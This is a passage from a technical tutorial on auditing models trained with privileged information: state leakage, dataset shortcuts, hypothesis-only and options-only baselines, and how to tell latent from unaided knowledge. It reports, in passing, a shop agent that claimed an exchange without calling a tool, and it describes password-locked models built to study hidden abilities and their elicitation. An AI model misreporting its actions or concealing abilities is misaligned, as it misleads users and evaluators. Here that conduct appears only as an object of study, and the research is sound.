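3. Change the hidden variable while keeping every observation the same. The policy's action probabilities should stay exactly the same. If they change, the state is reaching the policy through an unintended input. Then compare the policy's scores for each value of the variable.
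4. Count how often the policy gathers information before committing itself. Then make it gather the information and see whether it acts correctly.

Suppose an auditor runs these tests on three policies for the two-door task, with 1,000 episodes each.

| Result (invented figures) | Imitates a teacher that sees the state | Trained with a critic that sees history and state | Trained without the state |
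|---|---|---|---|
| Looks first | 0% | 96% | 70% |
| Opens the right door | 50% | 98% | 85% |
| Average reward | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Right door decoded from memory before looking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Right door decoded after a forced look | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Opens the right door after a forced look | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct when the reward is on the left | 100% | 98% | 85% |
| Correct when the reward is on the right | 0% | 98% | 85% |

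The critic's access to the state contributed 0.23 to the average reward. The imitation student scored 0.63 less than the policy trained without the state, but the student learned by imitation and the other policy learned from rewards, which could also affect the difference. A student that imitated a teacher limited to the student's observations would be a closer control.

The decoder does no better than chance before the policies look, so there is no sign that the state has leaked into their memories. The imitation student's 50% comes from choosing the left door in every episode. Training gave the left door only a slightly higher probability than the right, but the developer set the policy to always take its most probable action.

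After a forced look, this student nearly always opens the right door. It can use the evidence but never looks for it on its own, so further training should reward looking. If it had opened the right door only half the time while the decoder still scored 99%, the information would have been in its memory without affecting its choice. If the decoder had also failed, the auditor would need to examine the student's vision and memory.

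The same tests suit agents that work with software, where the hidden state might be the contents of a database. Developers have also used privileged teachers for language models, and Song and colleagues list Choudhury's 2025 work among the method's successes. Such an agent can check the state by querying the database or reading a file before it changes anything. When privileged text in the prompt replaces these lookups, an agent can act like Zou and colleagues' shop agent, which reported an exchange without calling a tool. An auditor can count the lookups in the agent's log and compare them with those of a matched control, then change a database entry that the agent has not yet read. If the agent acts on the old value without checking, it has not based its action on the database's current contents.

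## Looking for shortcuts in labels and data

The developer of a simulator decides what its full state contains, but in ordinary datasets, privileged information can also get into the inputs and labels by accident. The people and programs that produce labelled examples have the answers, and their methods often leave traces of those answers in the examples. A model can learn to use these traces instead of learning the intended skill. Testing on held-out examples from the same source won't reveal this, because they contain the same traces.

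### Three kinds of shortcut

Some features contain the answer, such as a worked solution that ends with the final answer. Chest drains are another example. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in medical imaging, mentions them among the visible objects that models have relied on. Doctors insert a drain to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a drain in a training image is a sign that somebody has already made the diagnosis. A new patient who needs a diagnosis usually has no drain. An auditor can look for such features by training a small model on $x^*$ alone and checking whether it predicts nearly every label correctly.

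Other cues come from the habits of the people who made the labels. The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) contains pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The model must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). To build the dataset, paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis of each type. Many wrote contradictions with words like "nobody" or "sleeping", so a model can often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

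Privileged features can also help a network memorise wrong labels. Suppose a careless annotator labels many images at random, and the network receives the annotator's identity during training. The network can use that identity to reproduce the wrong labels without learning false associations between images and labels. This shortcut may be useful because the finished network makes its predictions without the identity.

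### Training on part of the input

A partial-input test trains a model on information that should not be enough for the task. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure.

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the hypothesis.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test examples.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced examples.
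4. Test it on the reduced test set and compare its score with that of always giving the most common label.

For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. They traced some of the cues to the workers' instructions. In an example there about two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence mentioned "animals outdoors", and both words later turned out to be strong signs of entailment. Length was another cue, because about half of all hypotheses with at least 12 tokens were neutral.

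In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets. The hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and no better on the other four. On one of those six, it scored 86.6%, while the best published result for a model given both sentences was 80.6%.

Suppose an auditor checks a similar dataset with 1,000 test pairs and three equally common labels. A model trained on both sentences in each pair gets 850 pairs right, and one trained only on hypotheses gets 600 right.

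| Invented figures | Full model right | Full model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only model right | 560 | 40 |
| Hypothesis-only model wrong | 290 | 110 |

If the hypothesis-only model recognises a cue in a share $c$ of the pairs and guesses among the three labels on the rest, its accuracy is $c+(1-c)/3$. An accuracy of 60% gives $c=0.4$, so out of 1,000 pairs, about 400 contain a usable cue and another 200 are guessed correctly.

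The full model is right on 290 of the 400 pairs that the hypothesis-only model gets wrong, or 72.5%. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, call this the residual accuracy. The cues that the hypothesis-only model learned can't easily explain these 290 correct answers. For the 560 pairs that both models get right, the scores don't show how the full model reached its answers. It may have compared the sentences every time, or used a cue whenever there was one. The hypothesis-only model had only cues to learn from, but the full model could also use the premise. A high partial-input score therefore shows that a shortcut exists but doesn't show whether the full model uses it.

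Gururangan and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the SNLI pairs that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But pairs with cues may also be easier for other reasons. The 72.7% score also suggests that the model often used the premise, since the classifier got all of those pairs wrong using the hypothesis alone.

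A dataset can contain shortcuts even when its partial-input score is low. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with a code word in each sentence, so that only the two words together revealed the label. The code was no help to a model that read one sentence, but it let a model that read both get every label right. They also found that, in the real dataset, adding just the last noun of the premise raised a hypothesis-only model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a human reader. In one example, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis said that a boy was crying. Children near cameras in the training captions tended to be smiling, so the model correctly answered "contradiction".

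### Multiple-choice questions without the question

An auditor can run a partial-input test on a current language model by leaving the question out of the prompt. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning first usually helped the models when they had the question, but with only the options it helped in just 15 of 36 model-benchmark combinations.

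Some of these successes required real knowledge. In their written reasoning, models often tried to guess the missing question. On ARC, the guess matched the original question in 83% of the cases where the model then answered correctly, and in 9% of the cases where it answered incorrectly. The researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

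Changing the options gives more direct evidence of a shortcut. One question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only object not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, the model, still without the question, no longer chose the right answer.

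Newer and harder benchmarks have the same weakness. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU Pro, a test about images with ten options per question, when the model was given only the options, without the image or the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than when they had to answer in their own words. An auditor can make the same comparison to find out how much a model's score depends on the options.

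*BenchMarker* (2026) has three strong models answer each item without seeing the question, then flags items with shortcuts by majority vote. In its tests, models did much better on items they could answer from the options alone, but slightly worse on items flagged for shortcuts. Counting all the items that models answer correctly without the question can therefore give very different results from counting those flagged for shortcuts.

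### Breaking the link between cue and label

To find out whether a full model uses a cue, an auditor can build test examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) chose pairs that a weak baseline had labelled correctly, which usually indicates a cue, and rewrote the premises by hand so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicted a premise about a green field. The new premise put the girl in the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

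RoBERTa, a language model trained on the original data, averaged about 73% accuracy on 300 edited SNLI pairs. A word-based classifier that also took both sentences as input scored 16%. RoBERTa had therefore learned to use the premise despite the cues in its training data. But it got only 42% right when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment, so it may still have relied on cues there.

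Rewriting examples by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces each premise with a random one from another pair. The premise and hypothesis are then almost always unrelated, so the correct answer is "neutral". The test uses only pairs for which the model first gave an answer other than "neutral", and counts how often that answer changes. Results from deleting the premise would be harder to interpret, because the model might react to the unusual format.

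In tests on ten datasets, models' reliance on partial input depended mainly on the data. Adding examples to GPT-3's prompt raised its accuracy but made it less likely to change its answer when the premise changed, which an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

### Moving a cue that a program left behind

Programs that generate labels leave cues too. Xu and Gao studied benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of an agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. One benchmark, Who&When Pro, produces failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step, so its makers know which step is wrong. In the runs of one agent, ALFAgent, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error in 310 of 311 runs.

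Xu and Gao fine-tuned two small models on these labels, with two training runs each. They then filled in the missing reasoning after the error, which moved the cue to the end of the run but left the error where it was.

| Judge | Accuracy on original runs | Points lost after the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, not fine-tuned | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
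| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 99.7–100% | 35.7 and 30.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the added text lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by only 4.5 points, so the text itself was not the main problem. The fine-tuned judges clearly depended on where the reasoning stopped, but at most 8.4% of their answers changed to the new last step. The other answers that became wrong picked different steps after the error. An auditor should therefore measure the loss of accuracy as well as how often answers follow the cue.

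The wording of the faulty step was also a cue. A word-based classifier found the error in all 311 runs, even though it scored each step separately and could not compare steps. Because the cue never failed, no runs remain on which to measure residual accuracy.

On AFTraj, another benchmark, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors, but only 36 were found by both. The classifier found 65.7% of the errors the benchmark's makers had inserted and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Their overall scores were equal only because of the test set's mix of inserted and natural errors.

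A labelling convention can create the same kind of problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examined failures on TauBench's customer-service tasks. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures. For the rest, convention determined the labelled step, which was usually where the agent gave up. A rule that always chose the last step therefore nearly always matched the label where few failures had a real decisive step. On failures with a confirmed step, rules that used only position did little better than chance.

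### Varying how strongly a model encodes a cue

Sometimes an auditor cannot edit the cue. For example, a patient's age affects a chest X-ray in many small ways, and may also be a legitimate reason to suspect a disease. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore changed the model instead of the image. They use a four-step test, and count age as a shortcut if using it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance.

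1. Train a network with one output for the disease and another for age. Both use the same internal features.
2. Multiply the age output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features encode age more strongly, and a negative one removes information about age.
3. Freeze the features and train a simple predictor to estimate age from them. Its average error measures how much information about age remains.
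4. Repeat with many factors and random seeds, then check whether models that encode age more strongly also have error rates that vary more with age.

Brown and colleagues applied the test to effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and to acne in photographs of skin. For each dataset, they trained 125 networks, one for each combination of 25 factors and five random seeds. They removed selected patients from the training data to make the link between age and effusion stronger or weaker.

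| Training data | Difference in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original data | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Effusion, ages balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.075 |

The correlation is between the error in predicting age and how uneven the disease predictions were across ages. A negative value means that models with more information about age made more uneven predictions, which is a sign of a shortcut. The effusion results changed as expected when the researchers altered the data. In another test, race acted as a shortcut in predicting an enlarged heart. Some of the fairer models performed as well as the original.

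Measuring only how well the models encoded age would have been misleading, because a model can encode age without using it in a harmful way. Among effusion models that encoded age about equally well, error rates changed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the data with the stronger link between age and effusion.

Brown and colleagues found no clear shortcut for acne, although the models performed unevenly across ages and acne was closely linked to age. That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the acne correlation is almost as large as the one for the original effusion data. Only one of the two correlations is significant at the usual 5% level, but this does not show that they differ. The test also works only if the factors change the encoding over a wide range, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut causes.

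### Using a shortcut to absorb wrong labels

In *Transfer and Marginalize*, Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2022) designed TRAM's two output branches, or heads, to use information about annotators, such as their identity and how long they took to label. The heads and the body they share learn from different errors.

1. The body turns the input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$.
2. The privileged head $h_1$ predicts the label from $\phi(x)$ and $x^*$. Its errors update both the head and the body.
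3. The ordinary head $h_2$ predicts the label from $\phi(x)$ alone. Its errors update only the head.
4. After training, the developer discards the privileged head.

For a possibly wrong label $\tilde y$, the loss is

$$\ell\big(h_1(\phi(x),x^*),\tilde y\big)+\ell\big(h_2(\mathrm{sg}[\phi(x)]),\tilde y\big),$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the features as fixed.

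Suppose an annotator labels a picture of a cat as a truck. With the usual loss, the training signal on the score for "truck" is proportional to one minus the privileged head's probability for "truck". If the head gives "truck" 10%, the signal is 0.9, and the body may learn to associate cats with trucks. If the head learns from $x^*$ to give "truck" 99%, the signal is only 0.01, so the wrong label hardly affects the body.

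In *When does Privileged Information Explain Away Label Noise?*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Collier and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation by changing what the privileged head received. They trained on image datasets with many wrong labels and tested the ordinary head on correct labels. The table shows accuracy for an ordinary network and for TRAM with four kinds of $x^*$.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Annotator information | Whether the label is wrong | The label, only if it is wrong | Every label |
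|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 55.0% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 67.8% | 38.3% |
| CIFAR-10N | 80.6% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.3% | 48.9% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60.4% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 67.4% | 34.9% |
| ImageNet-PI | 47.7% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 56.5% | 41.0% |

TRAM did best when the shortcut in $x^*$ covered only the wrong labels. The privileged head could memorise those labels from $x^*$, while the body learned from the correct ones. When $x^*$ contained every label, the privileged head could predict them without the image, so the body learned little. Accuracy then fell below the ordinary network's on all four datasets.

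How much this shortcut lowers accuracy depends on the training method. When every label was used as $x^*$, a method that averages predictions over many values of $x^*$ scored 0.8% on ImageNet-PI. Compared with distillation without $x^*$, distillation with it lost at most 3.4 points on the three CIFAR datasets and about 11 on ImageNet-PI. A teacher that receives the label as input mostly repeats it, so the student's training is close to ordinary training.

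Real annotator information helped on only two datasets. In CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, it consisted of averages over batches of images, which give little information about any one label. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues then added a unique random vector to each example's $x^*$. This raised TRAM's accuracy by 0.6 to 3.4 points, although the vectors contained no information about images or annotators. They gave the privileged head an easy way to recognise and memorise individual examples. Random values can therefore help the network, so they are not a neutral control for TRAM.

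### Doubts about TRAM

Collier and colleagues' original gains from TRAM were small. On CIFAR-10H, with fewer wrong labels than in the later study, TRAM scored 70.1% and an ordinary network 67.0%. Distillation without privileged information also scored 70.1%. On a relabelled version of ImageNet, TRAM scored 72.5%, the ordinary network 71.7%, and distillation without privileged information 72.6%. Combining TRAM with distillation raised the scores to 71.8% on CIFAR-10H and 73.8% on the relabelled ImageNet, which is better evidence that TRAM adds something.

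Provodin and colleagues dispute that TRAM explains away wrong labels. In their simulation, TRAM worked as well with zeros in place of $x^*$. The true curve was $\sin(2\pi x)$, but random labels flattened the average label to $0.7\sin(2\pi x)$, and TRAM learned the flattened curve.

Provodin and colleagues also reinterpret an experiment by Collier and colleagues in which TRAM's advantage shrank when the network was smaller. Collier and colleagues argue that the smaller network could not memorise wrong labels, so TRAM had little memorisation to prevent. Provodin and colleagues suggest instead that the larger network had not finished training and that TRAM's architecture helped it learn faster.

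The architecture alone cannot explain the results of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, because TRAM's accuracy on CIFAR-10H ranged from 38.3% to 67.8% when only the content of the privileged information $x^*$ changed. The simulation may also have been too simple to show the benefit, since a small network fitting a smooth curve has little capacity to memorise individual labels. But the best kind of $x^*$ in Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments requires knowing which labels are wrong, and a developer who knew that could remove those labels.

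To measure what real annotator information contributes, an auditor should train three versions of TRAM, in which the privileged head receives the real information, zeros or random vectors, and compare each with an ordinary network at several stopping times. The auditor should also have experts relabel a sample of the training images to identify wrong labels. If the real information keeps the shared body from learning wrong labels, the ordinary head will reproduce fewer of those in the sample than it does when the privileged head receives zeros.

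## Establishing what the model knows unaided

Even on a test without shortcuts, a single unaided score isn't enough to establish what a model knows. A model that answers wrongly may lack the knowledge, or may have it but not express it under this prompt. A right answer may be a lucky guess or memorized from a test question in the training data. Separating these cases matters for privileged training because teaching a model something new and making an existing ability easier to use can raise the score by the same amount.

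### Definitions of knowledge

A single answer is an unreliable test of what a model knows, because the answer can change with the wording of the question or the random sampling. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt doesn't supply the ability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

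Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as ranking right answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$ with right answers $A$ and plausible wrong answers $W$, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score $S$:

$$K(q)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big].$$

The score can come from the model's output probabilities (external knowledge) or from its internal computations (internal knowledge). A stricter definition would also require the model to know related facts. For example, the model would count as knowing that Paris is the capital of France only if it also knew that Paris is in France.

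For an audit, a practical definition is that a model knows something unaided if it answers correctly in more than half of its attempts, across several wordings of the question, when the prompt contains no information about the answer. The threshold is arbitrary, so the auditor should fix it before testing and raise it where guessing often succeeds. An ability is latent if it appears only after many attempts, further training or an inspection of the model's internals. The definition of unaided knowledge reflects what users experience, since they can change a prompt but can rarely retrain a model.

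The methods below run from the least intrusive to the most.

| Method | What a success shows | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | The model can produce the answer, if guessing is unlikely to find it | The success rate may be low but not zero |
| New wordings and questions | The model did not need to have seen the question | The new questions may be harder |
| Solved examples in the prompt | The model needed guidance on format or approach, not more training | Another prompt might work |
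| Brief fine-tuning on unrelated examples | The ability probably existed already | The examples may have been too few or too different |
| Reading the activations | Information about the answer exists inside the model | The information may be in a form that the method cannot read |

### Repeated attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate is

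$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts in which every attempt is wrong. If a model gets 2 of 16 attempts right, its pass@1 is 12.5%. Of the 1,820 possible groups of four attempts, 1,001 contain only wrong ones, so its pass@4 is 45%. The auditor computes pass@$k$ for each problem and averages the results.

Repeated failure only puts an upper limit on a model's success rate. If all $n$ attempts fail, the 95% upper limit is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, which is 22% for 12 attempts, 17% for 16 and 0.3% for 1,000. If an auditor selects problems that the base model failed, some of those failures will have been bad luck. The auditor therefore needs to test the base model again on the same problems, or the trained model will seem to have learned more than it did.

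Guessing can make pass@k overstate what the model knows. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gives a pass@16 of $1-0.75^{16}$, or 99%. A high pass@k is therefore evidence of ability only when there are many possible answers. In mathematics, the auditor should also read some of the rare successes, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer.

### New wordings and new questions

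If test questions were in the training data, a model can answer them from memory. Robert and Qader cite evidence that this contamination affects the 2024 AIME. Some models could complete half of its problem statements from memory but failed on tests published after their training data ended.

An auditor can run the same check by giving the model the first half of each question and counting how often it completes the rest word for word. An exact completion is strong evidence that the model trained on the question, but a failure is weaker evidence that it didn't, because the model may have trained on a translation or a discussion of the solution.

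An auditor can test whether memory affects the score by changing the numbers in a question so that the answer changes too. Suppose a model gets 70% of the original questions right and 50% of the altered ones, and gives the original answer to 12% of the altered ones. Those answers point to memorisation. The other 8 points of the drop may only mean that the altered questions are harder. The auditor can measure the difference in difficulty by testing a model whose training ended before the questions were published.

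Contamination during the original training affects both the trained model and its matched control, so much of its effect cancels out when the contribution is measured. But if test problems are among the examples used for privileged training, only the trained model's teacher has their solutions, and the measured contribution will be too high. A developer should therefore search both the questions and the reference solutions for test material.

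### Examples in the prompt and brief fine-tuning

Few-shot prompting puts several solved examples before the question. This helps a model that can solve the problem but answers in the wrong format or stops too early. The examples should not resemble the test question so closely that they act as hints, because the result would then count toward a hint gap. If examples from another subject help just as much, the model probably needed to see the format rather than the method.

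Fine-tuning on a few examples goes further because it changes the model's weights. To find out how much ability this can bring out, Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker one when it didn't. They then tried to recover the strong behaviour without the password. Because the concealed ability is known, the result has a natural scale:

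$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{score after elicitation}-\text{locked score}}{\text{score with password}-\text{locked score}}.$$

If a model scores 10% without the password, 60% with it and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the concealed ability.

On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the concealed performance. A multiple-choice exam required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others. One worked solution can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability.

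The failures are just as useful to an auditor:

- Fine-tuning on subjects that the lock had never covered worked poorly. Unrelated examples can therefore miss an ability that the model has.
- Demonstrations from a weaker model brought scores above that model's own level, but often left them far below the score with the password.
- Reinforcement learning recovered most of the ability in programming, where the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak one and found few correct solutions to reinforce.
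- For the multiple-choice exam, the training prompts contained a correctly answered example, and the locked model learned to answer badly in spite of it. Failure with few-shot prompts is thus compatible with full ability.

The best score after elicitation is not an upper bound on what a model can do, because a better prompt or demonstration could always reveal more. Tests on locked models can show how well an elicitation method works, but only against one artificial kind of concealment. In a small experiment with invented functions, models trained from scratch in the locked state needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked by later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for natural reasons may also be harder to bring out than those that training has made prominent.

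Fine-tuning can also teach the model the ability being tested, in which case the final score overstates what the model knew before. An auditor can check for this by using the same examples to fine-tune a comparison model that lacks the ability. If the comparison model improves just as much, the examples taught the ability.

### Answers the model never gives

The last method uses a probe on the model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct.

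Gekhman and colleagues used probes to look for hidden knowledge, meaning facts for which a model's internal activations rank correct answers above wrong ones but its output probabilities do not. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model answered every question about 1,000 times, and another language model graded the answers. If a model never produced the correct answer to a question, the researchers added it to the list of answers to be ranked. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer.

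One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW also makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The list contained two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and reading the probability of "True", did so in five. The probe did so in all eight, although the model never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

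Across the three models, the probe's average $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never given it. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing correct answers to the sampled ones raised it to 32.0%.

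Even 1,000 failures therefore do not prove that a model lacks a fact. But the probe might be responding to something other than the fact. For instance, the added answers name real people and companies, while some of the sampled answers may be invented. An auditor who repeats the experiment could test this by adding answers that are correct for other questions of the same type. If the probe ranks those first just as often, it is detecting real names. The auditor should also vary the wording of each question, because Gekhman and colleagues used only one.

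### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe trains on labelled examples, so it can learn a skill that the model lacks. If the activations contain the numbers 12 and 34, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them even if the model can't.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

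| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe was almost as good at memorising random labels as at grammar, so its 97.3% on grammar is weak evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, still presents selectivity as the basic check on a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that the activations may contain the information needed for the control task even when its labels are random. The paper's prompting-based probe looked the least selective by this measure, although the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. A complementary check is to test the probe on people or companies left out of its training data, since it cannot have memorised their names.

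Conditional probing measures what the activations add to a simpler baseline, just as conditional usable information measures what $x^*$ adds to $x$. Hewitt and colleagues applied it to RoBERTa, where ordinary probes suggested that part-of-speech information faded in the deeper layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word itself had faded. For factual questions, the baseline could be the wording of the question and how common each answer is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) divides the gain from the activations by the headroom, which is the most that the full input could add to the baseline. If the baseline explains 50% of the variation in the target, adding the activations raises this to 58%, and the full input explains 60%, then the activations supply 8 of the 10 available percentage points, or 80% of the headroom.

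A successful probe still doesn't show that the model uses the information. The usual test deletes the activation direction that the probe reads, then measures how far the model's accuracy falls. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) found that this deletion doesn't remove the information. In one small model, a probe scored 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe trained afterwards scored 0.988. A model may store the same fact in two places, so deleting one copy leaves the other. Jiang proposes a replacement test that builds on an existing method.

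1. Train a probe, delete the direction it uses and train a new probe on what remains.
2. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance.
3. Run the model with all these directions deleted and measure its accuracy.
4. Delete the same number of random directions instead, and compare.

Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after this deletion, but less than 3% after random directions were deleted. The models were small and the tasks artificial, such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. The method also removes only information that a linear probe can detect, so a model that does well after the deletion might still be using the information in another form.

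### New ability or easier access

To find out what privileged training changed, the auditor should run the same tests on the base model, the trained model and the matched control. Suppose the three models get the following results on 200 new problems whose answers are too varied to guess.

| Test (invented figures) | Base model | Trained with solutions | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30% | 45% | 38% |
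| pass@64 | 70% | 69% | 70% |
| pass@1 after brief fine-tuning on unrelated examples | 44% | 46% | 45% |

The solutions contributed 7 points to pass@1. But the base model could already solve about as many problems given enough attempts, and brief fine-tuning nearly closed the gap, so the training mostly made an existing ability easier to use. Evidence for a new ability would be a group of problems that the trained model solves reliably in several wordings, while the base model and the control fail in hundreds of fresh attempts and after the same fine-tuning. Even then, the base model might have the ability without these methods bringing it out, so the auditor should describe it as new relative to the methods tried.

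The available evidence mostly suggests that training gives models easier access to abilities they already have. In the AMPLE-MATH experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the base model failed all the problems with the largest gains when it answered directly, but solved them 62% of the time when it thought first. In a separate test on competition problems, the gains were mostly on problems the base model had solved in some but not all of twelve attempts. Both results fit the finding in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* that a teacher in thinking mode can produce large gains without solutions. Robert and Qader also cite studies in which even a random training signal raised the scores of Qwen models, but not of Llama or OLMo models. A random signal contains no mathematics, so such gains must come from abilities the model already had.

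In Zuin and colleagues' base-nine experiment, the student learned a rule that its prompts never mentioned. This may not be an exception, because the model might already have been able to calculate in base nine and have learned only when to do so. Testing the base model with a prompt that specifies base nine would settle this.

Training can also raise pass@1 while reducing the number of problems a model can solve at all. Suppose model A always solves 50 of 100 problems and solves another 30 in one attempt out of five, while model B always solves 60 and never solves the rest. B has the higher pass@1, 60% to A's 56%. With 16 attempts per problem, A reaches 79% and B stays at 60%.

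*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports this pattern on science questions. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that could read one of the student's own correct attempts. In a variant, three teachers each read a different correct attempt. The baseline was GRPO, which used only rewards.

| Model and training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
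|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, one correct attempt | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 8B, three correct attempts | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B, one correct attempt | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, three correct attempts | 68.7% | 75.3% |

For Qwen3, the highest pass@1 with self-distillation is 1.5 points above GRPO's, which is within the variation between training runs. Pass@16 is about 5 points below GRPO's, well outside that variation. The table compares the two training methods but has no results for the untrained model, so it can't show whether self-distillation lowered pass@16 or GRPO raised it, although Robert and Qader describe the differences as a rise and a fall caused by self-distillation.

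Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain the difference with an idealised model of training. Suppose the base model gives one correct solution $y_1$ a probability $r$ times that of another, $y_2$. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model rewards both equally, so at its optimum the ratio stays at $r$. Under self-distillation with the same kind of penalty, of strength $\beta$, the ratio becomes

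$$r\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathbb E[u(y_1)-u(y_2)]}{1+\beta}\right),$$

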